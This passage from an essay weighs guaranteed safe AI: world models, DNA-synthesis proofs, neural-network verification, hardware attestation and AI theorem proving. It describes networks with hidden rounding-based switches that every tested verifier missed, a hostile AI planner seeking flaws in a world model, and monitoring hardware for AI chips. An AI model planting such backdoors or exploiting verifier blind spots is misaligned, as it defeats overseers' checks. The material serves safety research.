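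Another reader defended Carroll. He argued that the known laws would give the right freezing point for water if we had unlimited computing power, and that physicists usually know what each approximation omits and why. But he said he probably agreed with the critic about formal verification.

For a proof, the critic's point matters more. The specification of a bridge is about loads and cracks, so the world model has to describe them, with a bound on its error. Carroll's argument gives engineers good reason to think that no undiscovered force will bring the bridge down, but they cannot use it to work out how fast a weld weakens. Carroll himself writes that it would be "ludicrous" to claim that anyone understands the correct theory of higher levels, and his argument offers good reasons rather than a proof. A model can also leave out known physics, as the seL4 proof leaves out cosmic rays.

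Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked:

- Level 0: there is no explicit model, and the assumptions about the world are hidden in the training data.
- Level 1: the model is a trained simulator that nobody can inspect.
- Level 2: machine learning produces models of cause and effect, and people test whether it gives enough weight to models that scientists have proposed.
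- Level 3: human experts fully audit the models of cause and effect.
- Level 4: a formal proof shows that the model is a sound simplification of the fundamental laws of physics.
- Level 5: there is no model, because the specification has to hold in every possible world.

They cite Carroll in support of level 4, which they call very ambitious because it would take an immense amount of computation. To reduce the computation, they would build the model in modules, much as scientists treat a fluid as molecules and molecules as atoms. One system can also combine several levels, with a stronger model of its own sensors than of the people around it.

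### Limits without exact prediction

Even a perfect level 4 model would need facts about the starting state of the world. Dalrymple and colleagues concede in a footnote that physics alone cannot settle whether a molecule is toxic, because the answer depends on what human cells are like. Dickson thinks this problem deserves more attention, since collecting such data can be the hardest and most expensive part of modelling. His example is a map of human brain tissue that Google scientists completed in 2024. It covers one cubic millimetre, about a millionth of a brain, and takes up 1.4 petabytes. At that rate, a map of the whole brain would take up about 1.4 million petabytes. One of the scientists thought a whole-brain map was unlikely within the next few decades.

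Nora Ammann replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that only exact predictions require complete data. A sound overapproximation can set an upper limit on a quantity without specifying its exact value. The proof about the water tank, for instance, assumed only that the water started at 50 degrees or below.

Omohundro gives the example of a weight on a spring. If the spring's stiffness is 200 newtons per metre and the total energy of the weight and spring is at most 1 joule, the weight can never be more than √(2 × 1 / 200), or 0.1 metres, from its resting point. Calculating this limit doesn't require knowing the weight's starting position or speed, or simulating its path. Friction can only remove energy, so the limit still holds if the model leaves friction out. A reader doubted that anyone would find such a neat shortcut for a system as complex as a brain-sized neural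 network. Omohundro agreed that intelligent systems are hard to predict, and said he would constrain them instead.

The drawback of a cautious model is that it forbids harmless actions. Suppose a warehouse cart can drift up to 1 centimetre to either side at every step. After 100 steps, a sound model has to allow for a drift of 1 metre. If the real cart drifts 1 centimetre left or right at random, it will usually end up within 20 centimetres of its line. A gatekeeper that approves only actions proven safe would block the cart from going through a gap 100 steps away with half a metre to spare on each side, although fewer than one trip in a million would hit the edge.

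Regular measurement limits how much error a model must allow for. If a cart can drift by up to 1 centimetre per step, but measures its exact position every ten steps and steers back to its line, its drift never exceeds 10 centimetres. Measurement helps much less in chaotic systems, where errors multiply. An uncertainty of 1 millimetre that doubles at every step exceeds a kilometre after 20 steps, and a model that allows for all of it rules out almost nothing.

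### Whether a piece of DNA could harm someone

DNA synthesis is the hardest case because the danger is severe and the biology is poorly understood. Tegmark and Omohundro want synthesis machines to require a proof of safety before they run. Dalrymple and colleagues describe an AI that would verify, for each sequence, that the risk of harmful uses stays below a cautious limit. Its world model would cover how molecular structures relate to disease.

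Dickson points out that a DNA sequence can cause harm in many ways, such as by encoding a new virus or by being inserted directly into human cells with gene-editing tools. He argues that even for viruses alone, predicting the effect precisely would require simulating the virus and an entire human body, with its estimated 36 trillion cells, over several years.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds thinks scientists don't yet know enough to write such a simulation. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he says the proposal would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". He says that about 40% of the RNA in people is unknown, and that scientists recently found that some of it assembles into rectangles in the gut but don't really know what it does there. He adds that the calculations would require quantum chemistry.

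One reader complained that Dickson had attacked the most difficult version of the plan. The 2024 paper also suggests machines that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and Omohundro wants only a machine that makes nothing except what is on an approved list. Both proofs need a model of the machine but not of the human body. This answers the complaint well as far as the machine is concerned, but someone still has to know enough biology to write the list.

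Ammann proposes a way to include some of the biology in the proof. To guarantee that a virus cannot infect people, she says, scientists "just" have to work out whether each protein that the virus encodes can help it enter through each protein on the surface of human cells. Each calculation covers a patch of cell membrane with a radius of only 100 nanometres, and nobody has to predict how often a patient will cough. If no pair of proteins allows entry, the virus cannot infect a human cell.

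If a virus had 20 proteins and human cells displayed 3,000 kinds of protein, there would be 60,000 pairs to check. Checking them would take a lot of work, but far less than simulating a body. Ammann is right that Dickson's argument goes too far here, because ruling out one cause of harm can be much easier than predicting every effect.

However, her limit covers only that cause. A toxin can kill without a virus entering any cell, and many bacteria cause disease from outside cells. A virus could destroy crops without infecting a single person. DNA that someone inserts with gene-editing tools needs no viral protein to enter a cell. Checking one pair at a time could also miss an effect that requires several proteins together. And a virus that cannot enter human cells today might evolve the ability to.

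The same limit would also rule out some valuable medicine. Many gene therapies use a modified virus to carry a working gene into a patient's cells, so they would fail the test even when they work as intended. Some vaccines and cancer treatments also depend on a virus entering human cells.

Ammann accepts that her test would rule out some helpful gene therapies, and suggests a second stage. For each protein that might help a virus enter, scientists would look for an antibody that neutralises it. Machines would refuse to make a sequence only if no antibody could neutralise its protein. Hospitals would be able to make the antibodies on demand, and a large network would monitor the environment for the dangerous sequences. She says this is too hard for current technology in various ways and offers it partly as an illustration.

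### Simulated cells and predicted proteins

The simulation that Dickson cites as the most advanced of 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of a bacterium. Researchers chose a "minimal" cell, with fewer than 500 genes, to make the task easier. *Recent advances in modeling and simulation of biological phenomena* (2026) describes a whole-cell model of one such bacterium, JCVI-syn3A, that simulates its cell cycle. The model combines methods that track the movement of molecules with others that treat reactions statistically or as smooth changes in concentration. Simulations of crowded cells are still difficult to run for long enough that the results no longer depend on the starting arrangement.

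Human cells are harder to model than bacteria because they have many more genes and contain organelles, such as the nucleus and mitochondria, which bacteria lack. The remaining limitations listed in *Virtual Cells* (2025) include the difficulty of modelling several organelles at once, the amount of computation required, and data that often do not determine a model's parameters. One of its successful examples is again a bacterium, *Mycoplasma genitalium*, for which a model with 25 to 30 parts reproduces the cell's growth.

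Machine learning has made faster progress on narrower questions. AlphaFold 3 predicts how proteins fit together with other molecules. Google DeepMind's AlphaGenome and the Arc Institute's Evo 2, both from 2025, predict the effects of changes in DNA. Scientists judge these models by comparing their predictions with known cases, and none has a proven limit on its error for a new sequence. On the scale above, they are closest to level 1. To make misuse harder, Evo 2's developers trained it without the genomes of viruses that infect people, animals and plants, so its predictions are unreliable for the sequences that matter most here.

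Ammann's limit needs a predictor that never misses a real route into the cell. If a learned model were wrong about one pair in a thousand, it would make about 60 mistakes over 60,000 pairs, and a single missed route would be enough for an infection. Developers could lower the threshold so that the model flags more pairs as dangerous, but that would forbid more harmless sequences, and they would still have no proof that the model catches every real route.

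### A small chance of error at every step

A guarantee can allow for a model that is sometimes wrong. In another footnote, Dalrymple and colleagues suppose that someone has proved a policy safe for n steps in the model, and that the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. The model is then right at every step with probability at least (1 − ε)^n, so the policy is safe in the real world with at least that probability.

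Over a million steps, the guaranteed probability of safety is 0.999999^1,000,000, or about 0.37, for ε = 10^-6, and about 0.999 for ε = 10^-9. A controller that acts once per second takes a million steps in less than 12 days. Over a year, its guaranteed probability of safety falls to about 0.97 for ε = 10^-9 and almost to zero for ε = 10^-6. The true probability may be higher, because errors in the model can be harmless.

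The formula also holds only if ε bounds the chance of an error at each step given that the model has been right so far. If engineers can bound only the overall chance of an error at each step, the most they can guarantee is 1 − nε. Over a million steps, this makes little difference if ε = 10^-9, but if ε = 10^-6 the guarantee drops to zero.

It is hard to show that the error rate ε is small enough. If engineers watch N independent steps without seeing an error, they can be 95% confident that ε is below about 3/N. To show that it is below one in a billion, they need three billion steps without an error, which would take 95 years at one step per second. A thousand tanks running at once could do this in about five weeks. But the result applies only if the tests resemble later use, and engineers would learn little about frozen pipes from five weeks of tests in mild weather.

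Developers can also use several models and require the policy to be safe in all the plausible ones. For the tank, one model might assume that heating stops as soon as the current does, and another might include the heat left in the element. Dalrymple and colleagues propose using machine learning to find many such candidates and weigh them against the data. They warn that many learning methods are confidently wrong in new situations. Calculating the weights exactly is usually too slow, but they think approximations may work and can improve with more computing power. If none of the candidates describes the real heater, though, a policy can be safe in all of them and still be unsafe in the real tank.

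### A planner that picks the model's mistakes

A model's error rate in ordinary use can greatly understate its error rate when an AI uses it to search for the best plan. Suppose a delivery company's model covers 1,000 routes that each take between 30 and 60 minutes. It predicts 999 of them correctly, but it leaves out a closed bridge on the last one and predicts 20 minutes. A driver who picks a route at random has a 0.1% chance of choosing that one, but a planner that picks the fastest predicted route will always choose it, because the error makes it look faster than all the others.

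The mistake makes the route look attractive, so even a planner that isn't hostile could choose it. A hostile AI could also search deliberately for mistakes, including ones that make a harmful plan look safe. In either case, ε depends on which planner chooses the actions, so engineers who measured it under one planner would have to measure it again for a more capable one.

Omohundro gave bridges as an example of models that work. The world has about five million of them, and the design rules are reliable enough that a collapse makes the news. A reader replied that the rules work for people who want the bridge to stand, and that he expected he could easily follow them and still build one designed to fall down. Omohundro agreed that today's engineering practice would probably not withstand powerful adversaries. The proofs he wants would rule out hidden flaws of this kind as long as the model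 of steel, concrete and attackers is sound.

A sound overapproximation protects against a planner that looks for mistakes in the model. Evidence that the overapproximation is right nearly all the time isn't enough, because it has to be sound everywhere, including in strange situations that nobody would have entered without an AI's help.

Dalrymple and colleagues dispute the claim that the world is too complex to model. Many scenarios in which people lose control assume that an AI can carry out complicated plans very reliably. If an AI can predict the world that well, they argue, it must be possible to build sufficiently accurate world models.

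This answer is only partly convincing. The AI's knowledge might be inside a network that nobody can interpret. The AI also has an easier task than a verifier, which has to rule out harm from every plan it approves. The AI needs only one plan that works, and it can adjust its course along the way, just as a general can win a battle without predicting every way it could go.

### People on the pavement

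Dalrymple and colleagues would account for human behaviour by giving the model a set of things each person might do and having the verifier check them all. If the set includes everything people are physically able to do, nobody's behaviour can make the model wrong. But the verifier may then be able to prove very little, because any guarantee would have to hold whatever people do.

Suppose a self-driving car travels at 14 metres per second, or about 50 km/h. It reacts in half a second and then brakes at 7 m/s², so it stops in 2.5 seconds and 21 metres. If the model allows any pedestrian to run in any direction at 3 m/s, someone 7 metres to the side of the car's path could be in front of it before it stops. The car would have to slow down for nearly everyone on the pavement. It could stop within 2 metres only if it drove no faster than about 10 km/h. Even then, a pedestrian could run into the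 car after it had stopped, so the specification would have to exclude such collisions.

Engineers can make the set smaller by assuming, for example, that people on the pavement do not suddenly run into the road. Mobileye's safe-distance rule relies on a similar assumption about how hard the driver in front will brake. A proof can then cover a car travelling at normal speed, but the assumption fails if a child runs into the road after a ball. A third option is to give such events a probability, which somebody has to measure for different streets, times of day and kinds of weather.

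Persuasion is even harder to handle this way. A commenter asked Ammann how anyone would produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology. Another suggested assuming that messages below some number of bits can't manipulate anyone, and limiting the AI to such messages, but admitted that nobody knows the right number. There may be no such number, since a single bit is enough to answer "yes" when an official asks whether to launch a missile.

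### Cars on real roads

Self-driving cars are a fair test of world models because there is plenty of data on traffic. Dalrymple and colleagues propose that such a car satisfy a full specification in a defined set of scenarios and a smaller set of core safety rules everywhere else. They expect the world model to be partly statistical, with some parts learned from data and others written by experts. It would describe the car's parts, other road users, the weather, and people's preferences and aims. A backup system would rely on weaker assumptions about the road, and runtime monitors would switch to it when the main assumptions failed.

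That is a sensible design, but it still needs a good description of traffic. Sanjit Seshia, one of the 17 authors, and other colleagues have pointed out that engineers can be very uncertain about how many people and vehicles are around a car, let alone what each will do. A model that allows every possible movement of every road user on its list does not protect a cyclist the sensors have missed.

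Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several cities. The main public evidence for their safety comes from testing and crash records. Operators restrict where the cars may go, which keeps driving conditions closer to those they have prepared for. The cars entered service without the complete, sound world model that a formal guarantee would need.

Crash records from self-driving cars count against the claim that only a proof can make AI safe enough to use, but they are less reassuring about the dangers that worry Tegmark and Omohundro. The records are useful because most crashes are small enough for engineers to learn from, and because other drivers rarely try to make the car fail. Nobody can collect a comparable record of engineered pandemics.

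### Written and unwritten assumptions

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that doubts about world models apply to every approach to AI safety. Any strategy relies on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and a world model makes them explicit. They add that if nobody can model the world well enough to ensure that an AI meets some specification, presumably nobody can ensure it by other means. Ammann argues similarly but more cautiously that it is not clear her approach needs more assumptions, or more doubtful ones, than others do.

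A written assumption is useful because people can check it. A company that trains a chatbot on human ratings assumes that raters notice harmful answers, but may never have written this down or tested it.

Some safeguards depend on fewer facts about the world than others, or on facts that are easier to check. The fuse on a hot-water tank has to melt at the right temperature, but it works without a model of the controller or of how much hot water the household uses.

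A written model also contains only what its authors thought to include. The 2005 model of the Wi-Fi handshake was public, but no one published an attack on what it left out until 2017.

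## Whether the network and the machine can be proved

Even with the right specification and world model, a proof needs an exact description of the system. A neural network has one because its weights are a list of numbers, but the list is usually too long for a verifier to handle. The design of the machine that runs the network only describes how the machine should be built, so somebody has to establish that the factory followed the design and that nobody has altered the device since.

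### The property that verifiers usually check

Changing a photograph in ways no person would notice can make a neural network classify it differently. Most research on verifying networks therefore concerns robustness. For a network N, an input x and a small bound ε, the verifier tries to prove that N puts every input within a distance ε of x in the same class as x.

A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 brightness values. If each can change by at most 2 in either direction on a scale from 0 to 255, there are up to about 10^2147 possible images. A single proof can cover all of these images, which are too many to test one by one.

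The proof covers only images close to that one photograph, and it shows only that the network's answer is stable. If the network mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign, a verifier may be able to prove that it makes the same mistake for every similar image.

### Bounds for a single neuron

The simplest way to prove robustness is to follow ranges of numbers through the network. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(2a − b), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves others unchanged. If a is between 0.4 and 0.6 and b is between 0.1 and 0.3, the smallest value of 2a − b is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 and the largest is 1.2 − 0.1 = 1.1. Both are positive, so the neuron's output is between 0.5 and 1.1. The verifier passes this range to the next layer and continues until it has a range for the score of each class. If the lowest possible score for "stop sign" is above the highest possible score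 for every other class, the verifier has proved the property.

The ranges are sound but can be much too wide. If a later neuron computes a − a, the answer is always 0, but a verifier that records only that a is between 0.4 and 0.6 gets a range from −0.2 to 0.2, because it treats the two copies of a as if they could differ. Neurons in a real network often depend on the same inputs, so these errors build up from layer to layer. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), a textbook, says that such methods can make "stupid mistakes" but work well in practice.

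A verifier can narrow the ranges by splitting the problem into cases. With a between 0.4 and 0.5 in one case and between 0.5 and 0.6 in the other, the range for a − a shrinks to between −0.1 and 0.1. But halving the range of every input creates 4 cases for two inputs and 2^3072 for the photograph. The verifier can instead split on neurons, since each ReLU either passes its input on or returns zero. If the ranges don't determine which of the two happens for 50 neurons, there may be 2^50 cases, or about 10^15. The best tools keep track of how neurons depend on one another and split only where necessary.

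In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, as Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) note in *No Soundness in the Real World*. So no known method is fast for every such network, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. A particular network may still be easy to verify. One early set of test problems used 300-neuron networks that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions. These problems originally took from seconds to days each, and some runs never finished. The latest competition for verification tools gave each tool under two minutes per problem.

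### The networks in the 2026 competition

In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report on 13 tools that the organisers compared in July. The table lists some of the networks.

| Network | Parameters | Inputs that can vary | What the tools try to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controllers for simple physical systems | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | The system stays within safe limits |
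| Collision adviser for aircraft | 13,000 | 5 | The advice is right for given positions and speeds |
| Two small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | Small changes to an image do not alter its class |
| Predictor for a power grid | 4,000–680,000 | 22–402 | Its solutions break the grid's limits by no more than a set tolerance |
| Generator of road images | 500,000–68 million | 5 | The car in the image is about as far away as requested |
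| VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million | Up to 150,528 | Small changes to an image do not alter its class |

The proofs about controllers and the power grid are close to what supporters of guaranteed safe AI want, because they concern a physical system and not just the stability of an answer. They still depend on a world model. In one similar benchmark, the world model is a small neural network that approximates a drone's motion.

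The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main part of the competition, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. But the researchers who proposed the problems had often simplified them to make verification possible. For instance, they made the vision transformers shallow and narrow and gave them fewer attention heads, the parts that relate different pieces of the input to one another.

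Training a network to be easier to verify also tends to make it less accurate. One benchmark includes networks trained this way. Among those tested on small image changes, the network with the best combination of accuracy and provability classifies 83.5% of unaltered test images correctly. Only 66% are both classified correctly and proved to keep that classification when pixel values change by up to 2 levels out of 255. When the changes can be four times as large, a similar network classifies 57% correctly, and 35% correctly with a proof. Ordinary networks classify well over 95% of the same unaltered images correctly.

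AI companies rarely publish the size of their leading models, but some openly available language models have about a trillion parameters. That is roughly 7,000 times as many as VGG16 and more than 13 million times as many as the vision transformers.

### Language models

The competition's language benchmark gets around the size of a language model by having the tools check only a small network that uses the model's output. The language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. The small network, with about 4,000 parameters, then decides from the list whether, for example, someone is asking if they are talking to a robot. Researchers reword a sentence in several ways and draw the smallest box around the resulting lists. The tools try to prove that the small network gives the right answer everywhere in the box. The proof does not cover the language model that produced the numbers,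 so a new wording could fall outside the box.

Verifying the language model itself is harder, partly because transformers multiply pairs of numbers that both depend on the input. If x and y are between 0 and 1, their product is no greater than either, so either can serve as an upper limit. When x is 0.9 and y is 0.1, the product is 0.09, so y is the closer limit. When the values are swapped, x is closer. A verifier that kept both limits for every product would soon have too many cases to follow. An older method always uses the same limit. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) searches for the mixture of the two that makes the proof most likely to succeed.

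In some tests on six-layer transformers, their method could verify changes up to 3.6 times as large as the older one could. But each test covered changes to only one word in a text that the model had to classify as positive or negative, and no transformer had more than six layers. Liu and colleagues say that verification of transformers is still at a very early stage. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that the main methods apply only to small networks so far, but predicts that people will be able to verify individual properties of models with billions of parameters.

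Hatfield-Dodds goes further in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, where he calls model weights "completely intractable to reason about", even for a model with only a few billion parameters. That claim is too strong for networks designed for verification. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) certify image classifiers with one to two billion parameters. They build each layer so that it never increases the distance between two inputs. The whole network therefore can't increase the distance either, whereas ten layers that could each double it would give a limit of 1,024 times the original distance, which would usually be useless. Suppose the network answers "cat" when its score is above zero and "dog" when it is below. If a picture scores 0.3, no change to the picture smaller than 0.3 can change the answer to "dog".

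This approach requires a specially designed network. Hu and colleagues left out attention, the central part of a transformer, because they had no straightforward way to limit how far it spreads inputs apart. Robustness is also a much simpler property than those that matter most for AI safety. A person can ask for help with a biological weapon in many ways whose numerical representations are far apart, so even a robust network might refuse one wording and answer another.

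### Rounding errors and hidden switches

Most proofs about networks treat the weights and calculations as exact, but computers round. In a common format with 32 bits per number, 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 comes to 0, because the format cannot represent 16,777,217. If the computer subtracts first, it gets 1. Chips that do many sums in parallel may add the same numbers in a different order each time.

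Szász and colleagues used such differences to build networks with a hidden switch. The networks behave well in exact arithmetic but can detect features of the computer they are running on, such as the order in which it adds, and then give wrong answers. Every verifier they tested failed to detect the switch. Making the verifier's own arithmetic more precise does not help, because it still analyzes the network in exact arithmetic rather than as it runs on the computer.

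Hatfield-Dodds says that conclusions that treat these rounded numbers as real numbers are "completely irrelevant". In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) tested how much rounding matters, using a certifier that had itself been formally proved correct. For three normally trained image classifiers, he searched for test images that the certifier had approved but that a permitted change would move into another class, and found none at the usual size of change.

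He then altered one classifier's weights to add a million to each neuron in a late layer and subtract the effect afterwards. In exact arithmetic this makes almost no difference, but in rounded arithmetic some small numbers are lost when added to such large ones. The classifier's accuracy barely fell, from 98.40% to 98.33%. The certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 images, but at least 24 of those approvals were wrong. With another classifier, at least 370 approvals, or 7.9%, were wrong.

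So Hatfield-Dodds overstates the problem for ordinary networks, but he is right about networks from an untrusted source, which might include an AI that helps to train its successor. Murray also offers a remedy that adds a proved allowance for rounding. It loses few certificates on most of the networks he tried, but it works only for a simple type of network.

Verifiers can also have ordinary bugs. In the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a counterexample they had claimed to find. The winner did so once. Another tool did so 955 times, largely because of a late programming error. Ladner and colleagues eventually want every tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check, so that users no longer have to trust the tool.

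### Extracting the algorithm

Supporters of formal verification have two ways to avoid proving anything about a large network. One is to put a gatekeeper around it, as Ammann and Omohundro propose. The network's size then no longer matters, but the gatekeeper still needs a specification, a world model and a machine that nobody can tamper with.

Tegmark and Omohundro also suggest extracting the algorithm that the network has learned and running it as ordinary, verified code. A network is already a program in a sense, a very long series of multiplications and additions, and copying its weights into another programming language would not make it easier to verify. Extraction helps only if there is a shorter description of what the network does.

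Researchers can sometimes work out the algorithm that a small network has learned for a mathematical task. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small transformer added numbers on a clock face with 113 hours. It used sines and cosines to turn addition into rotation. The following year Eric Michaud, Max Tegmark and colleagues automated a similar process for simple networks trained on 62 tasks, such as adding binary numbers. Their system produced working Python code for 32 of the tasks.

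Jason Gross and colleagues tried to use this kind of understanding in proofs, also in 2024. They studied tiny transformers that pick the largest of several numbers, and found that the better they understood a network, the shorter they could make a proof about its accuracy. But a trained network contains many small errors with no pattern. A short proof has to assume the worst about each one, and together these assumptions can make the proof's bound on accuracy useless. This is likely to be a bigger problem in larger networks.

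By 2026 researchers could prove some statements about parts of a real language model. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) studies GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters and 12 layers. In a test on five text samples, its method certified 47.9% of one kind of statement about attention in the second layer for very small changes to the input, compared with 0.2% for a standard method. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) proposes describing transformers using automata, simple mathematical machines whose behaviour is much better understood. Neither approach yields a program that could replace a language model.

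Tegmark's vericoding results are better, but in those tests the AI wrote programs to meet given specifications, and nobody had to extract a program from a neural network's weights.

### Whether explicit code can compete

Hatfield-Dodds likes the idea of using AI to write verified software, but not as a replacement for general AI. He doubts that explicit code will outperform machine learning at what machine learning does best, though he would happily use the code wherever it did. He expects code to fall short on some tasks, and people would still have to deal with the risks of using networks for those.

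History mostly supports his view. Programmers spent decades writing explicit rules for translating languages and recognising objects in pictures, and learned systems then outperformed those rules. Tegmark and Omohundro can reply that people devised those rules, and that an AI could write down the much better ones a network has found. But a network may recognise a cat through millions of slight regularities, none of which matters much alone. Code that included them all would be as hard to verify as the network, and leaving most of them out would probably make it recognise fewer cats.

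The objection matters less for tasks with a short, exact solution, such as checking a password or finding the fastest route on a map. Verified code may well be better for these tasks because it takes less computing power to run and never makes a careless mistake. The objection matters most for conversation, persuasion and open-ended planning, which are also among the abilities that worry AI researchers most.

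His other objection is that a tool can easily become an agent. Suppose a company releases a verified planning tool that only answers questions. A user connects it to a robot and writes a short program that repeatedly sends the tool the robot's camera picture, asks which command would best achieve some goal, and carries out the answer. The tool has not changed, but together with the program it now pursues a goal in the world.

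How serious this is depends on the tool. A verified route planner in a loop can drive a van to the wrong address, but it cannot plan to copy itself onto another computer. A tool that can plan almost anything could do more harm. Its proof might show that each plan achieves the user's goal in the world model, which would help a user whose goal is harmful. The developer could require every plan to be safe, but then the specification would have to cover whatever a robot might do over thousands of steps. The robot could instead reject any command that lacks a proof, as under Tegmark and Omohundro's provable contracts, but the user can choose a robot without this check.

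### Is this the machine in the proof?

Andrew Dickson asks how anyone could know that the device in front of them is the one the proof describes. His example is a DNA synthesis machine with a proof that it cannot make anything harmful. A buyer can check every step of the proof and still not know whether the wires and transistors match the design, or whether somebody has added a backdoor. To find out, the buyer might have to take the machine apart, and giving people that much access creates security risks. Someone using a chatbot over the internet cannot even see the machine it runs on.

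Dickson concludes that proofs about physical systems would need intensive and continuous inspections. Dalrymple and colleagues had hoped for certificates that all parties could check with minimal trust in one another. The parties could realistically check the mathematics this way, but they could not tell from the certificate whether a particular machine is the one it describes.

Engineers can partly address tampering by surrounding a chip with sensors or a mesh of fine wires that detects when someone opens the case. The chip erases its secret key as soon as it detects tampering, so an intruder gets a working chip that can no longer prove its identity. Banks already protect their most important keys in devices like this. The sensors have to be sensitive enough to catch a careful attacker without reacting to heat or a bump in transit. If a million chips each had a 0.1% chance of a false alarm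 per year, about a thousand would erase their keys for no reason each year.

A device with a secret key can also identify its software to someone far away, which is called attestation:

1. The user sends the device a new random number.
2. A protected part of the chip computes a short fingerprint of the program that the device has loaded.
3. It signs the fingerprint and the random number with its secret key.
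4. The user checks the signature with the manufacturer's help and compares the fingerprint with that of the proved program.

The random number prevents the device from sending an old answer. If everything works, the user knows which program is running without visiting the machine. But the user has to trust the manufacturer, and the signature shows only that the signer had the key.

Dalrymple, Ammann and other researchers developed a proposal called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, which combines these ideas for AI chips. A tamper-resistant enclosure would hold the AI chip and a second, simpler processor, which would monitor the AI chip and block anything that broke the agreed rules. The rules might limit the size of a training run, for example, and the parties could change them by an agreed procedure. Because the second processor would be simple and its design open, people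 could verify it much more thoroughly than the AI chip. The second processor could also confirm that the owner had obeyed the rules without revealing what the owner was computing.

### When secure processors fail

In January 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre, a family of flaws in processors from all the major manufacturers. A program could extract another program's secrets through side effects of the way processors save time. The processors still computed the results specified in their manuals. Most formal models of hardware described only those results and left out timing, so a proof that two programs could not read each other's memory could remain valid while one extracted the other's secrets. The seL4 proof had always assumed correct hardware, but few people would have guessed that nearly every fast processor broke that assumption in this way.

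Manufacturers and programmers have since added defences, which often slow computers somewhat, and researchers have added timing to some of their models. As with the Wi-Fi handshake, a proof could cover the problem once somebody had discovered it.

Attackers with physical access to the machine have more options. In 2025, several academic teams defeated the secure modes of Intel and AMD server processors with equipment costing about $50 to $1,000. Some teams obtained keys used for attestation, which would let an operator pass off an unprotected machine as a protected one. One team showed that this could also undermine attestation for Nvidia's AI chips, because that attestation relied on the processors next to them. Intel and AMD said they had not designed these products to withstand such physical attacks.

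That limit is reasonable for a company that rents computers in a guarded data centre and mainly fears other customers. It works poorly for an agreement between rival countries, because the suspected country owns the building and can spend years in a laboratory with a stolen or spare chip. The 2025 attacks show that the secure processors now in use cannot handle this harder case, but they do not show that the flexHEG enclosure, which is meant for it, would fail.

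Inspectors could make up for part of the weakness by examining a random sample of the devices. If someone has altered 100 chips out of 10,000, inspectors who pick 300 at random have about a 95% chance of including at least one altered chip. They could even take all 300 apart. But if one altered chip is enough to do harm, their chance of picking it is only 3%, and they would still have to recognise the alteration.

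Cryptography could let users check an online chatbot's computation without trusting the hardware. The company publishes a fingerprint of its model, then attaches to each answer a zero-knowledge proof that this model produced it, without revealing the weights. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) describes a system that does this for GPT-2 in under 25 seconds, with a proof of about 101 kilobytes, though it does not yet handle long answers. Larger models would need much more computing power. Such a proof would answer Dickson's question about which model is responding, but a company could supply one with every answer and still run a different model on another machine.

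## Whether AI that writes proofs removes the limits

The 2023 plan requires far more proofs than people could write by hand. Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledged that AI could not yet verify software on its own, but they thought machine learning was about to transform automated theorem proving, as it had several other fields of AI after about 2014. A year later, Omohundro cited experts who expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026. Andrew Dickson agreed that AI would probably make proofs easier, but he expected it to help much less with specifications and world models, which he considered the harder part.

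### Competition problems and longer theorems

Automated provers have improved quickly. The best success rate on miniF2F, a set of olympiad-style problems, rose from 26% to 63% in about a year, according to Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. By August 2025, Seed-Prover had reached 99.6%, according to *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025). It had also solved more than half of PutnamBench, a harder set from a competition for North American undergraduates.

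By October 2026, AI had solved nearly all of PutnamBench. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (Lwin, 2026) reports proofs of all 672 problems in Lean, at an average cost of $4.72 each. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) reports proofs of 669 of them, and of all six problems from the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, which the model is unlikely to have seen in training. Both papers used general-purpose models without further training. Lean checked every proof, so a convincing but wrong argument would not have counted.

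Tegmark and Omohundro were therefore right that a revolution was coming. The forecast about PhD-level proving is harder to judge, because a good student can solve a competition problem within hours, while a PhD student may spend years on a question without knowing whether it has an answer.

The longest proof that Lwin describes is closer to research. GPT-6 Astra proved that every calculation eventually stops in the calculus of constructions, a small formal language related to the one behind the proof checker Rocq. The proof is about 28,600 lines of Lean, a seventh the length of the seL4 proof. But mathematicians had proved the theorem decades earlier, and a human operator gave the AI some strategic guidance.

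### From specification to proved program

Proofs about programs matter more for the 2023 plan than proofs about mathematics. In vericoding, the AI receives a specification and writes both the program and the proof. Bursuc and colleagues, including Tegmark, built a benchmark of 12,504 specifications to test this. One task is to write a program that adds two numbers stored as lists of bits. The specification requires the result to contain only zeros and ones and to have the right value, but lets the AI decide how the program does the addition.

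| Language | Specifications | Best single model | At least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 3,029 | 67.5% | 82.2% |
| Verus (for Rust programs) | 2,334 | 30.9% | 44.3% |
| Lean | 7,141 | 17.9% | 26.8% |

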